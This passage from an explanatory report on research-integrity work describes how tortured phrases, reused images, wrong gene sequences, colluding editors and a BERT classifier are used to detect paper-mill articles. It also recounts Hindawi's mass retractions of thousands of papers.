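Here α is the chance that a group's true distribution of scores falls outside its margin. They set α to 1/120, so that the chance of this happening in any of the six groups is at most 6/120, or 5%. The margin is then 8.4 percentage points for the 389 suspect abstracts and 23.4 points for a group of 50. At least 72.6% of abstracts like the suspect ones would score 0.9 or more, compared with at most 59.4% of translated Chinese abstracts. The formula assumes that the abstracts are independent, which is doubtful if one paper mill supplied many of them, as the matching dates suggest. The translated abstracts also came from a single Chinese journal, which is a narrow sample of translated prose.

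The detector was more useful for comparing journals than for judging papers. In the large Elsevier sample, 72.1% of the abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems* scored 0.7 or more. Among the other journals with at least 25 such abstracts, the highest share was 13.6%, in a mathematics journal. That gap was a good reason to look into the journal. But an editor who flagged every abstract in the sample with a score of at least 0.9 would have had about 4,200 articles to investigate, with at most 75 from the journal with the known problem.

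Cabanac later concluded that the phrases came from spinners, not language models. In 2025, the publisher Sage retracted a paper on coronary arteries that used "cardiovascular breakdown" to mean heart failure, and wrote in the retraction notice that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that he could reproduce the phrases with Spinbot but not with language models, and that the paper came out in February 2022, months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected the notice in January 2026, Retraction Watch reported.

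### How the Problematic Paper Screener works

A tortured phrase is easier to check than a score, because anyone can read the phrase and judge whether it is wrong. The Problematic Paper Screener, which already searched for SCIgen's templates, began searching for tortured phrases in March 2021.

The process starts with the list of fingerprints. Each entry pairs a phrase with the term that the author probably meant, and some entries have conditions. "Profound learning" is a common enough expression in education, so the Screener counts it only in papers that also contain "deep learning". For "magnetic cell separation", it skips any text containing "with MACS", since those papers are probably using the name of a real laboratory technique.

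The Screener then submits the fingerprints to Dimensions, which indexes the text of about 130 million publications. Some searches allow other words within the phrase. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a phrase followed by "~5" matches any text in which all its words occur within a window of five. For instance, "128 pieces"~5 matches a garbled version of "128 bits" even if another word separates the number from the noun.

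Most single matches are very weak evidence of machine paraphrasing. The Problematic Paper Screener lists "brain organization" as a garbling of "neural network", but the phrase retrieves 25,353 papers, many of which must be about how brains are organised. It also lists "Corvus corone" as a possible garbling of an algorithm named after crows, but this is the Latin name of the carrion crow and retrieves 4,621 papers.

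The public table therefore lists a paper only if its text matches at least five tortured phrases, or one that could hardly have an innocent explanation, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*, which its makers updated in June 2026, only 3% of the papers with at least one match meet this threshold.

A person then reads the listed paper and marks it as problematic or genuine. This step matters for papers like Besançon's essay, which quotes so many tortured phrases that he expects the Screener to flag it. He relies on a human assessor to see that he is writing about them. Reading is the slowest step. In October 2021, the Screener's lists, including those for SCIgen and similar programs, held 2,088 papers, of which volunteers had assessed only 744, according to Cabanac and colleagues.

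If the paper is problematic, the assessor can post the phrases on PubPeer alongside the terms a reader would expect. The post gives the publisher something specific to investigate. Other readers reply with phrases they have noticed, and Cabanac's team adds the ones least likely to cause false alarms to the search list.

### How often the Screener is wrong

Hautemulle (2022), in *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*, reported that at least two tortured phrases appeared in 416 papers from 2018, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021. The list had 550 phrases at the time. According to Hautemulle, requiring two phrases ensured that at least 98% of the flagged papers were cases of plagiarism.

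If that is right, the method was accurate enough for a rare problem. Nearly 6 million articles came out in 2021, so the Screener's 30 wrong flags (2% of 1,500) would be about five per million articles. The GPT-2 detector flagged 3% of the Elsevier sample, and at that rate it would have flagged about 180,000 of the year's articles.

The 98% figure comes from volunteers who knew which phrases the Screener had found in each paper, and who could confirm that a phrase was tortured without finding the stolen source. The figure is a precision, so it doesn't account for spun papers that the search missed. It was also measured with a list of 550 phrases. A longer list gives a genuine paper more chances to match two entries by accident, which may be one reason the public table now requires five.

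In 2025 Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues tested the matching itself. Their paper, *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, described a program that searches an article's text directly, without going through Dimensions. They ran it on papers that the publisher Hindawi issued from 2020 to 2022, using fingerprints based on the Screener's list. Together, the program and the Screener flagged 3,371 papers, but only 1,948 of these, or 58%, were flagged by both.

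Clausse and his co-authors then checked 200 of the results by hand. In 100 cases, both tools had found listed phrases in the same article. Another 48 were false positives, which they attributed to how the Screener queries Dimensions and how Dimensions indexes figures and special characters. The remaining 52 were false negatives. Some came from faults in the fingerprint list, and others occurred because the new program skipped figures, tables and references, where tortured phrases also appear.

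These results do not contradict the 98%, because they concern raw matches before anyone has read the paper. The 200 cases came from the top of a list and were not a random sample, so the error rates may not hold for the rest. But two programs that search for much the same phrases in the same papers should agree far more often than 58% of the time. The disagreement suggests that a publisher who relies on either tool alone will miss papers that the other would have found. It also strengthens the case for having a person check the matches.

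### Medicine, social science and software

The first 30 phrases came from computer science, where the investigators worked. Volunteers in other fields soon added their own. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) gives "bosom peril" for breast cancer, "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure and "lactose bigotry" for lactose intolerance. A doctor who searches for papers on breast cancer may never see one that uses "bosom peril", but an automated literature review could still include its results.

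Machine-paraphrased papers were harder to catch in the social sciences. In *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025) looked for abbreviations that no longer matched the words next to them, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". To predict such errors before anyone had seen them in print, they took abbreviations and their full names from two social science thesauri, ran them through Spinbot and kept the 121 that came out garbled. Using these and 42 phrases already on the list, they found 26 problematic documents.

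They also tried flagging every mismatched abbreviation in a repository of 87,233 social science documents, which gave 9,322 candidates. By the time of writing they had checked 5,048, most of which were false alarms, and found five problematic documents. Many of the mismatches were legitimate translations, such as "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", where the letters stand for the French name. Ordinary vocabulary was also a problem, since "civil war" and "internal war" are both real terms. The method works best in fields where everyone uses the same name for a thing, and social scientists often use different ones.

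Software engineering provides a rare estimate that does not start from the Screener's flags. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) closely read 101 papers drawn at random from those published between 2019 and 2023 and found tortured phrases in two. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Even the low end is several times the rate that Hautemulle reported for the literature as a whole in 2021, under 3 papers in 10,000. The field may be worse than most, or the Screener's two-phrase rule may miss many papers that a careful reader would catch.

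### Who uses the list

The Problematic Paper Screener searches published papers and does not accept uploads, so publishers that want to check manuscripts have to download its list and run it in other software. By mid-2026 the Screener named twelve publishers that used its list or results, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, IEEE and Taylor & Francis. It also named the STM Integrity Hub and a dozen companies that sell integrity software.

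The evidence behind these names varies. It includes a July 2025 press release from Springer Nature, a job advertisement that mentions the Screener for Cambridge University Press, and retraction notices for several others. Retraction notices show that a publisher acted on a flag after publication, but not that it checks manuscripts beforehand. That difference matters at IEEE, where *Year after year* found conferences that accepted questionable papers in successive editions. Besançon counted 6,583 IEEE papers with tortured phrases in 2025.

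### Whether the signal is fading

The Screener can search only for phrases that somebody has noticed or predicted. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, tried to remove this limit with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Their program hides each word of a phrase in turn and uses SciBERT to estimate how probable that word is in its context. It then averages the logarithms of the probabilities and flags the phrase if the average is below −8, a typical probability of about 1 in 3,000 per word.

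The program also looks for the original term by finding the closest phrase in a matching source. In a test on 300 sentence pairs, it restored 23.67% of the terms, even though Maiti and colleagues had supplied the correct source each time. About 60% of the test phrases were artificial, made by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus. An improbable phrase may be a new technical term, so a person would still have to read the flagged passage.

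Publishing the list lets any journal screen its submissions for free and lets an accused author see the exact grounds for suspicion. But it also creates another weakness, because a paper mill can download the list and correct the listed phrases before submitting a manuscript. Cabanac and colleagues warned in 2021 that screening was likely to start this kind of arms race.

Language models have made even that effort unnecessary, because they normally keep technical terms intact. Besançon did get tortured prose from one by telling it to replace every word of his abstract with a synonym. It changed his reference to visualization concepts to "specific depiction notions". Someone hiding plagiarism has no reason to give such an instruction. Cabanac has suggested that models may one day learn tortured phrases from the papers that contain them, but he knew of no case as of early 2026.

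Tortured phrases should therefore have become rarer after 2022, but the published totals cannot show whether they have, because Hautemulle's yearly series ends in 2021 and the later figures are running totals from a list that kept growing. The table combines figures from Cabanac and colleagues, *Year after year*, and Clausse and colleagues.

| Date | Phrases on the list | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
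| October 2021 | 276 | 1,694 |
| Late 2023 | about 4,000 | more than 12,000 |
| Early 2025 | 6,545 | 18,582 |

The list passed 7,000 phrases by May 2025 and 8,000 by February 2026. Each new phrase can bring up papers from any year, so the number of flagged papers would have risen even if nobody had used a spinner since 2021. In one IEEE journal, flagged papers rose from 51 in 2022 to 117 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Engineering publisher pulled 57 papers in a day for peer review ‘irregularities’* (2024), but the rise could come from new papers, new phrases or both.

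People kept using spinners after ChatGPT arrived. The five problematic documents from the social science repository date from 2023 and 2024. Retractions continue too, but they often come years after publication, so they are a poor guide to current practice. Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sage retracted 34 papers from 2017 to 2025, partly for tortured phrases. In October, Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers with such phrases, including one that called smart grids "savvy lattices".

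Odd synonyms remain useful for cleaning up older literature, and they still catch some newer papers. Counting flagged papers by year of publication, with the list and the threshold held fixed, would show whether spun papers are becoming less common. The count could fall even if plagiarism didn't, because plagiarists who switch from Spinbot to a chatbot would no longer be counted.

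## How are paper mills found when the prose looks normal?

A phrase search finds nothing in a paper written in ordinary English with the right technical terms, so investigators look for evidence of how paper mills advertise, produce manuscripts in bulk and get them past editors. Much of this evidence shows up only when they compare papers. For example, they may find that an image also appears in another article, or that an editor accepted many papers the journal later retracted.

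### What a mill sells

A mill mainly sells places on author lists. For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses in seven countries, including India, Iraq, Latvia and Russia. Three of the businesses advertised on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. Many advertisements give a topic, the journal or its ranking, and a price for each position. The median price was $788 for first author, $676 for second and $420 for fifth. At median prices, a paper with five authors would bring in about $3,000. One Indian business also sold authorship of textbooks and places as an inventor on patents.

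An investigator can search for an advertised title after the paper comes out. In *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), Anna Abalkina found that a Russian mill had sold papers to more than 800 researchers in at least 39 countries. But when one Russian business noticed that investigators were watching its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles based on papers that other people had already published. Anyone who trusted those contracts would have accused innocent authors. The fakes were recognisable only because they listed a price of zero and had a purchase button that did not work. Mills also change the text between advertisement and publication, and often place the paper in a different journal.

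A place on the author list costs more once a journal has accepted the paper, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026). A late request to add an author is therefore a warning sign, although it has also long been common at universities to add senior colleagues who did no work on a paper.

Contact details and affiliations can also connect papers. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, and *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors* (2026) warns that some of these reviewers are mill members using fictitious email addresses. *Cell and developmental biology* (2024) notes that others use addresses that imitate those of reputable institutions. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers, each with at least one author who lists the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network"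 as an affiliation. Patents and clinical guidelines frequently cite these papers.

### Reused images and wrong gene sequences

Biologists often use Western blots, which show proteins as dark bands on a pale background. The bands and the background smudges are irregular, so two separate experiments should not produce identical ones. In 2018 Jana Christopher, who worked for the publisher FEBS Press, reported a set of manuscripts whose authors had no obvious connection but whose blots had the same background and suspiciously similar bands. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (2024) explains that somebody had probably pasted bands from one collection onto one empty background. Investigators named another mill the "tadpole paper mill" after the shape of the bands in its blots. By March 2021 Elisabeth Bik and other volunteers had listed more than 1,300 papers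 that they suspected came from mills.

A duplicated image does not by itself point to a mill, because a single dishonest laboratory can manipulate figures and a careless one can duplicate an image by mistake. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, checked the images in 20,621 papers by eye and found problematic figures in 3.8%. At least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when unrelated groups publish the same image. Programs such as ImageTwin and Proofig now search many papers for these matches, even if somebody has flipped, rotated or spliced the image, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026).

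The DNA and RNA sequences printed in genetics papers are even easier to check. To measure a gene or switch it off, researchers use a short stretch of DNA or RNA, often about 20 letters long, that matches the gene, and they print its sequence so that others can repeat the experiment. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, and Cyril Labbé, who built the SCIgen detector, worked with colleagues to develop a program called Seek & Blastn that checks these sequences. It extracts each sequence and its stated target gene from the text, then looks the sequence up in a genetic database. If the sequence matches a different gene, or none, the program flags it for an expert to check.

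Mills are prone to this mistake because they reuse templates. Someone adapting a paper about one gene to another may change the gene's name throughout but leave the old sequence in place. Honest researchers also copy sequences wrongly, so one error doesn't prove fraud. But an experiment with the wrong sequence could not have worked as described, which is a reason to doubt the results whoever wrote the paper.

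### Editors who accept too many bad papers

An editor also has to accept these papers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) examined the editors of *PLOS ONE*, one of the few journals that name the editor who handled each paper. The data covered 276,956 articles and 18,329 editors. The journal had retracted 702 of the articles, and 2,241 had comments on PubPeer.

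Any busy editor will accept a few bad papers, so the study tested whether each editor had more retractions than bad luck would explain. It assumed each accepted paper had a probability of retraction equal to the journal's rate for that year. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of retractions, and the Poisson binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching any higher number. For example, about 0.25% of all *PLOS ONE* papers were retracted. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers should see 0.25 retractions, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 150,000.

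With more than 18,000 editors, a few very unlikely records will turn up by luck. Richardson and colleagues therefore used a stricter significance threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the editors they flagged would be false alarms. The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments, with some overlap. Some editors had also sent their own papers to flagged colleagues unusually often, and including them brought the total to 45.

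Those 45 people were 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but they handled 30.2% of the retracted ones. *PLOS ONE* retracted about one in 17 of the papers they accepted, compared with one in 560 for the other editors. It had also retracted papers written by 25 of the 45. One group, active from 2020 to 2023 and spread across four countries, sent most of its submissions to other members of the group. The journal retracted more than half of the papers that the group accepted, with nearly identical notices.

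The gap between 1 in 17 and 1 in 560 probably overstates the difference in quality. A journal that suspects an editor is likely to recheck everything that editor accepted, and so find more to retract. But extra scrutiny can't explain why the editors kept handling one another's papers. They may have worked for a mill or done each other favours, and the study could not establish which. It did not name anyone, but *Nature* later identified five of the editors, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

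Fast acceptance had exposed problems at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, but it was a less useful clue here. The study flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but only seven authors favoured those editors. *PLOS ONE* had once encouraged its editors to be quick.

### Batches, brokers and growth

To see whether fake papers are mass-produced, Richardson and colleagues built a network from PubPeer reports of duplicated images. Each article was a point, and a line joined any two that shared an image. The network had 2,213 articles and 4,188 lines, and its largest connected group contained 622 articles. A program then divided the groups into more closely connected clusters.

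If mills work in batches, the articles in a cluster should appear at around the same time and with the same publishers. The study measured this with Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a cluster's articles from a given year, and the sum is over all years. H is 0 if every article appeared in the same year, and 2 if the articles are spread evenly over four years. Nearly every cluster was far more concentrated by year and by publisher than it would be under random assignment. Some of this concentration may reflect how volunteers search, since a person who finds one bad paper will probably look through the same journal next. Only 34.1% of the articles had been retracted, even though a shared image means that at least one of the two studies did not happen as described.

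Some businesses arrange publication without necessarily writing the papers. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian company, lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of its website show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large commercial index, later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020, or 33%, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals overall. ARDA then replaced dropped journals with new ones, which Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping". They also downloaded the archives of five journals from the list and found that 34% to 98.7% of each journal's articles were outside its subject, such as an article on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care.

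Mills prefer some subjects to others. The study compared six neighbouring fields of RNA biology, which all had correction rates between 1.5% and 2.5%. The retraction rate was about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 but peaked at around 4% for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), Richardson suggests that mills like fields where they can fit new combinations of molecules and diseases into a template.

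Finally, the study compared how fast different groups of papers were growing. The yearly rates in the table follow from its doubling times.

| Papers published each year | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific articles | 15.0 years | 5% |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years | 59% |

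The last row is the least certain. It is based on 32,786 papers that experts had listed as suspected mill products, and those lists grow when people search harder as well as when mills sell more. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been common and only recently come to light. The evidence that journals are not keeping up is stronger. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected papers that the researchers could trace, and the researchers estimate that about 25% of such papers will ever be retracted.

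### A classifier for cancer papers

Lists of known cases leave out the mill papers that nobody has noticed. Scancar and colleagues tried to estimate how many of these exist in cancer research, using the classifier described earlier, which they published in the *BMJ* in January 2026. It uses BERT, a language model that sorts text into categories rather than writing it.

One study used 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database tags as coming from paper mills, and 2,202 papers presumed genuine. The researchers trained BERT on 70% of these papers, tuned it on 17.5% and tested it on the rest. The classifier splits each title and abstract into sentences, estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper, and flags the paper if the average probability is above a threshold. It classified 502 of the 551 test papers correctly, an accuracy of 0.91. Its accuracy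 was 0.93 on a separate set of 6,194 papers, in which the suspect ones came from lists made by image investigators.

Scancar and colleagues then ran the classifier on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% a year in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited, the share passed 10% in 2022. The classifier flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer but less than 2% of papers on subjects such as survivorship and end-of-life care, where there are fewer molecules to swap.

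### From papers flagged to papers faked

A standard correction uses the classifier's recall and false positive rate to turn the share of papers it flagged into an estimate of the base rate:

flagged share = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The *BMJ* paper reports sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. Its two tests give quite different answers:

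| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 239/276 = 86.6% | 2,698/3,094 = 87.2% |
| False positive rate | 12/275 = 4.4% | 27/3,100 = 0.9% |
| Corrected base rate | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Genuine papers among those flagged | about 108,000 | about 21,000 |
| Precision | 59% | 92% |

The precision of 70% that Scancar and colleagues estimated does not fit the screening result. With their assumed base rate of 10% and the first test's error rates, the classifier would have flagged 12.6% of the papers, but it flagged only 9.87%. A precision of 59% fits both the test and the screening result.

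Even these figures are more precise than the tests justify. The first test had only 275 genuine papers, so the true false positive rate could be from about 2.5% to 7.5%, which would put the base rate from 9% down to 3%. The larger second test narrows the range, but only if its genuine papers, mostly from elite journals and Nordic institutions, resemble ordinary ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 9.87% of ordinary genuine papers, it could have produced the same result with no mill papers in the collection.

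That extreme case is unlikely. The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, when mills were rare or absent, and 2% of papers from the United States. Its false positive rate on those papers can't be much higher. The early papers are an imperfect comparison, though, because fewer of them dealt with the molecules that later became popular with mills.

### Is it detecting Chinese authors?

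The estimate depends heavily on cancer papers from Chinese institutions. The classifier flagged 36% of them, which is 68% of all the papers it flagged. It could have learned to recognise the English or the research topics of Chinese hospitals instead of fraud. Scancar and colleagues tried to prevent this by including 600 highly cited Taiwanese papers and 101 papers from Chinese institutions among the genuine ones, but all 101 came from *Cell* and three other elite journals.

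Scancar and colleagues also point out that Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers that the classifier missed, but only 47% of all the papers in the two tests. If the classifier were biased against Chinese authors, they argue, it should miss fewer of their papers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only mill papers can count as misses, and most of the mill papers were Chinese. Half of the test papers were genuine, and few of those were Chinese, so around nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese for the overall share to reach 47%. A classifier that missed mill papers at random would therefore also have produced a figure of about 90%. Checking for bias requires the false positive rate for honest, ordinary Chinese papers, which can only be measured by verifying a large sample of them by hand. Scancar and colleagues suggest this as future work.

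The training papers are another weakness. Retraction Watch's staff apply the "paper mill" tag according to how they interpret publishers' notices, and publishers investigate to very different standards. Mills that no publisher has caught may also use templates that don't appear in the training papers. If so, the classifier would miss more than 13% of mill papers, and the true base rate would be higher.

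Scancar and colleagues also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong gene sequences or problems with the cells used. It flagged 72% of them using only their titles and abstracts, which would not normally contain the sequences. This is probably the best evidence that it detects more than style. A fairer test would have compared these papers with others on the same genes, from the same countries, whose sequences were correct.

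In March 2026 HIFA's *BMJ: AI for detecting paper mills* reposted the BMJ's editorial on the study, which calls the work "timely and necessary" and says that large-scale detection "might be feasible". The same research group used the classifier again to screen 33,159 papers from 20 leading cancer journals, and flagged 12.3%. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest and tended to cite one another. Adam Day, who founded the fraud-detection company Clear Skies, objected that the classifier's false positives might have affected the result, as Xu (2026) reported for China Science Daily in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍*. Adrian Barnett, a statistician in the group, replied that some flagged papers may be genuine but that the sample was large enough for the overall trend to hold.

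A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a classifier that consistently flags the wrong papers. If the classifier tends to flag papers on fashionable topics, those papers would attract more citations without any manipulation. But they should also attract more readers, and the flagged papers had unusually few, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026). We would expect many citations and few readers if mills sell citations along with papers.

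Scancar and colleagues say that similar text does not prove fraud. A flagged paper may be honest work that a mill copied or that was modeled on a mill paper.

### What a language model can hide

The share of flagged cancer papers levelled off after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons: publishers may have begun to stop mill papers, mills may have used AI to replace their templates, or the database may not yet have listed all the recent papers. The data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but mills could easily change their templates and several other traces.

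| Trace | What a mill would have to do to remove it | Cheap with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sentences | Have a language model reword each manuscript | Yes |
| Wrong gene sequences | Look up each sequence before submitting | Yes |
| Reused images | Generate new images for each paper | Increasingly |
| Missing raw data | Generate data that fit the results | Increasingly |
| Public advertisements | Sell privately, to fewer customers | No |
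| Co-authors who have never met | Sell each paper to one existing team | No |
| Editors who favour the mill | Recruit more editors and spread papers among them | No |
| Customers citing one another | Stop selling citations | No |

Asking for raw data used to be an effective test. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* (2021) recounts that when the journal's editor discovered mills were targeting it, he refused to publish or review anything further until the authors supplied their original data. Ten accepted papers and 30 under review were dropped. In virtually every case the authors never replied, even after as many as ten reminders. A mill could now respond with fabricated data. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that AI can produce realistic datasets that meet the expected statistical standards but do not come from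 any experiment.

Mills can also avoid inventing data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Spick, 2025) describes papers based on NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. Each paper links one factor, such as a nutrient, to one disease and ignores other factors that might explain the link. A systematic search found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. Nobody has shown that mills wrote them, but a mill could easily produce papers like these. Because the data are real and there are no blots or gene sequences to check, the remaining problem is bad statistics.

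The traces in the lower half of the table come from how mills do business, so better writing does not remove them. Singer recommends checking for implausible ties between authors and editors. A mill can still make these ties harder to see, and a network of genuine collaborators may look much the same. The bigger obstacle is that most journals do not publish the name of the editor who handled each paper, so only their publishers can run the test that exposed the group at *PLOS ONE*.

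## What happened after papers were flagged?

In 2022 Hindawi, an open-access publisher owned by Wiley, searched its records for editors and reviewers working together to get papers accepted. It later retracted more than 11,000 papers. Volunteers had been posting warnings about its journals for over a year.

### The warnings at Hindawi

Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2021 for a reported $298 million. Much of Hindawi's growth came from special issues, collections of papers on one theme run by a guest editor instead of the journal's usual editors. *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (Flintoft, MacCallum and colleagues, 2023), a Wiley white paper, describes how paper mills exploited these issues. A mill would impersonate a researcher or pay a real one to act as guest editor, then propose a theme broad enough to cover almost any manuscript. It supplied the papers and the reviewers, accepted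 its own submissions and collected money from the authors. Some of those authors had written genuine papers and were paying to get published faster.

In 2021, volunteers began commenting on PubPeer about Hindawi's special issues, sometimes posting more than 100 comments a day (Zhang, 2023, *Is Hindawi “well-positioned for revitalization?”*). James Heathers, a critic of the publishers who blogs as jamesclaims, reports in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that Hindawi papers had drawn more than 2,000 comments before August 2022. Wiley and Hindawi had said publicly that they did not actively monitor PubPeer and investigated a comment only when someone brought it to them.

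According to the account Hindawi gave Retraction Watch, a chief editor raised concerns in April 2022 about papers in one special issue. Staff found odd patterns among the reviewers and used new software to look for the same people in other journals. In August a larger team, with data analysts and lawyers, began mapping the links between suspect reviewers and editors. The team found reviews with duplicated text, reviews that came back extremely quickly, and a few people who had written a great many reviews. In late September Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals.

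Flintoft and colleagues credit Hindawi's staff with discovering the manipulation and write that outside researchers began noticing it "around this time". The PubPeer comments were earlier. Heathers says the publishers noticed only in August 2022, 20 months after the purchase, but Hindawi was already investigating in April of that year.

The volunteers couldn't see the reviews, so they could not have mapped the reviewer rings, but they could see plenty of other evidence. Nick Wise, the investigator who helped to create the highly cited cat, looked at a special issue with 62 papers. Only four gave a contact email address that matched the author's institution, while 51 gave addresses from a single university, many with nearly consecutive numbers. Anyone could have found this on the papers' first pages. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*,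 Wise said that publishers don't treat rapid growth as a red flag "because it is their business model". Months before the first retractions, Wiley's chief executive had praised Hindawi for publishing 36% more articles than the year before.

Hindawi paused its special issues in mid-October 2022 and had every unpublished manuscript reassessed, but Zhang found that special-issue papers kept appearing from November to January. In July 2023 one journal published an article it had accepted 604 days earlier, although Hindawi had announced the journal's closure in May.

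Wiley left the retractions out of its quarterly report in December 2022 and first told investors about them the following March, according to Zhang. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, Heathers adds that Wiley's annual filings never listed paper mills as a business risk. He also attributes a $3.7 million legal settlement to a shareholder lawsuit over Hindawi, but that claim is weak because the footnote he quotes mentions only "a previous acquisition".

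### Retracting papers in bulk

An editor who suspects a paper normally writes to the authors, may contact their university, and decides that case alone. Hindawi had thousands of suspect papers, so in early 2023 it designed a faster procedure. Assessors with doctorates, mostly working for outside contractors, answered a questionnaire about each paper. They looked for six warning signs:

- a subject outside the scope of the journal or special issue
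- contradictions in the description of the research
- a mismatch between the research and the data said to be available
- inappropriate citations
- incoherent or irrelevant text
- manipulated peer review

At least two people assessed each paper, and a third settled disagreements. Software combined the assessors' answers into a score, and Hindawi retracted any paper that reached the threshold. Staff also used PubPeer comments and programs that looked for plagiarised or suspiciously fast reviews.

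The procedure was itself a detector, but Wiley published no error rate for it. The white paper does not give the threshold, the weight of each sign or the share of papers on which assessors disagreed. Every retraction notice listed all six signs and stated that the investigation had found "one or more" of them, without specifying which. Flintoft and colleagues explain that standard wording saved time and that details would have helped the mills.

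The retractions that people have examined individually look justified. In Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), Elisabeth Bik describes a retracted paper whose title refers to a treatment for sores. The text discusses acne, which it places on the lower leg, in patients aged 40 to 79. It cites an article on measuring skull tumours as evidence about treating acne. Another paper reports on newborns admitted to "XXX Hospital". Bik chose these papers to show what reviewers should have caught, so they provide little evidence about how many borderline papers Hindawi retracted.

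Manipulated peer review was much easier to establish than machine authorship. A publisher keeps every review, along with the account that sent it and the time it arrived. If two reviews of unrelated papers contain the same paragraphs, an investigator can compare them without judging the science. One corrupt reviewer also casts doubt on every paper they handled. Hindawi chose its first 511 papers for retraction based on "reviewer activity alone".

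Publishers had no comparable record of how an author produced a text. Flintoft and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that there was no reliable way to detect the output of language models. Even with a perfect test, a publisher would have had to show why machine-written text made the paper unreliable. Corrupt reviewing was enough by itself to justify retraction, because the journal could not vouch for a paper that nobody had honestly checked.

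But readers can learn very little about a paper from a retraction on these grounds. The research may be invented, or it may be sound work by someone who paid for faster publication or happened to submit to a compromised special issue. Hindawi says in its notices that it had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. Researchers who treat such retracted papers as known fakes, for instance to train a classifier, will therefore probably include some genuine ones.

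Authors had little recourse. The corresponding author could register agreement or disagreement, and Hindawi kept the answer on file. An author could not easily win by showing that the experiments were sound, because the case was about how the paper had been reviewed. A reader pointed out in a comment at Retraction Watch that Hindawi's terms also ruled out refunds of the publication fee.

Many authors never replied. In 2025 the *International Wound Journal*, another Wiley title, retracted 242 papers for manipulated peer review. Nearly 80% of the notices recorded no response from the authors and 15% recorded disagreement, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* (2025). Both paper mill customers and honest authors who expect to lose have good reason to stay silent.

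Guest editors could also be victims. Hindawi sent letters to several hundred guest editors, banning them from editing or publishing in its journals. Yet a university inquiry into one guest editor, a doctoral student, reported that someone had stolen his identity and that he had never answered an email about the special issues.

### Closed journals and lost revenue

The 511 retractions were a small part of the total. Wiley announced another 1,200 in April 2023. By December, Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 papers that year. That was more than Retraction Watch had ever seen from all publishers combined in a single year, according to its article *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). The two-year total had passed 11,300 by May 2024, according to NAICU's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024).

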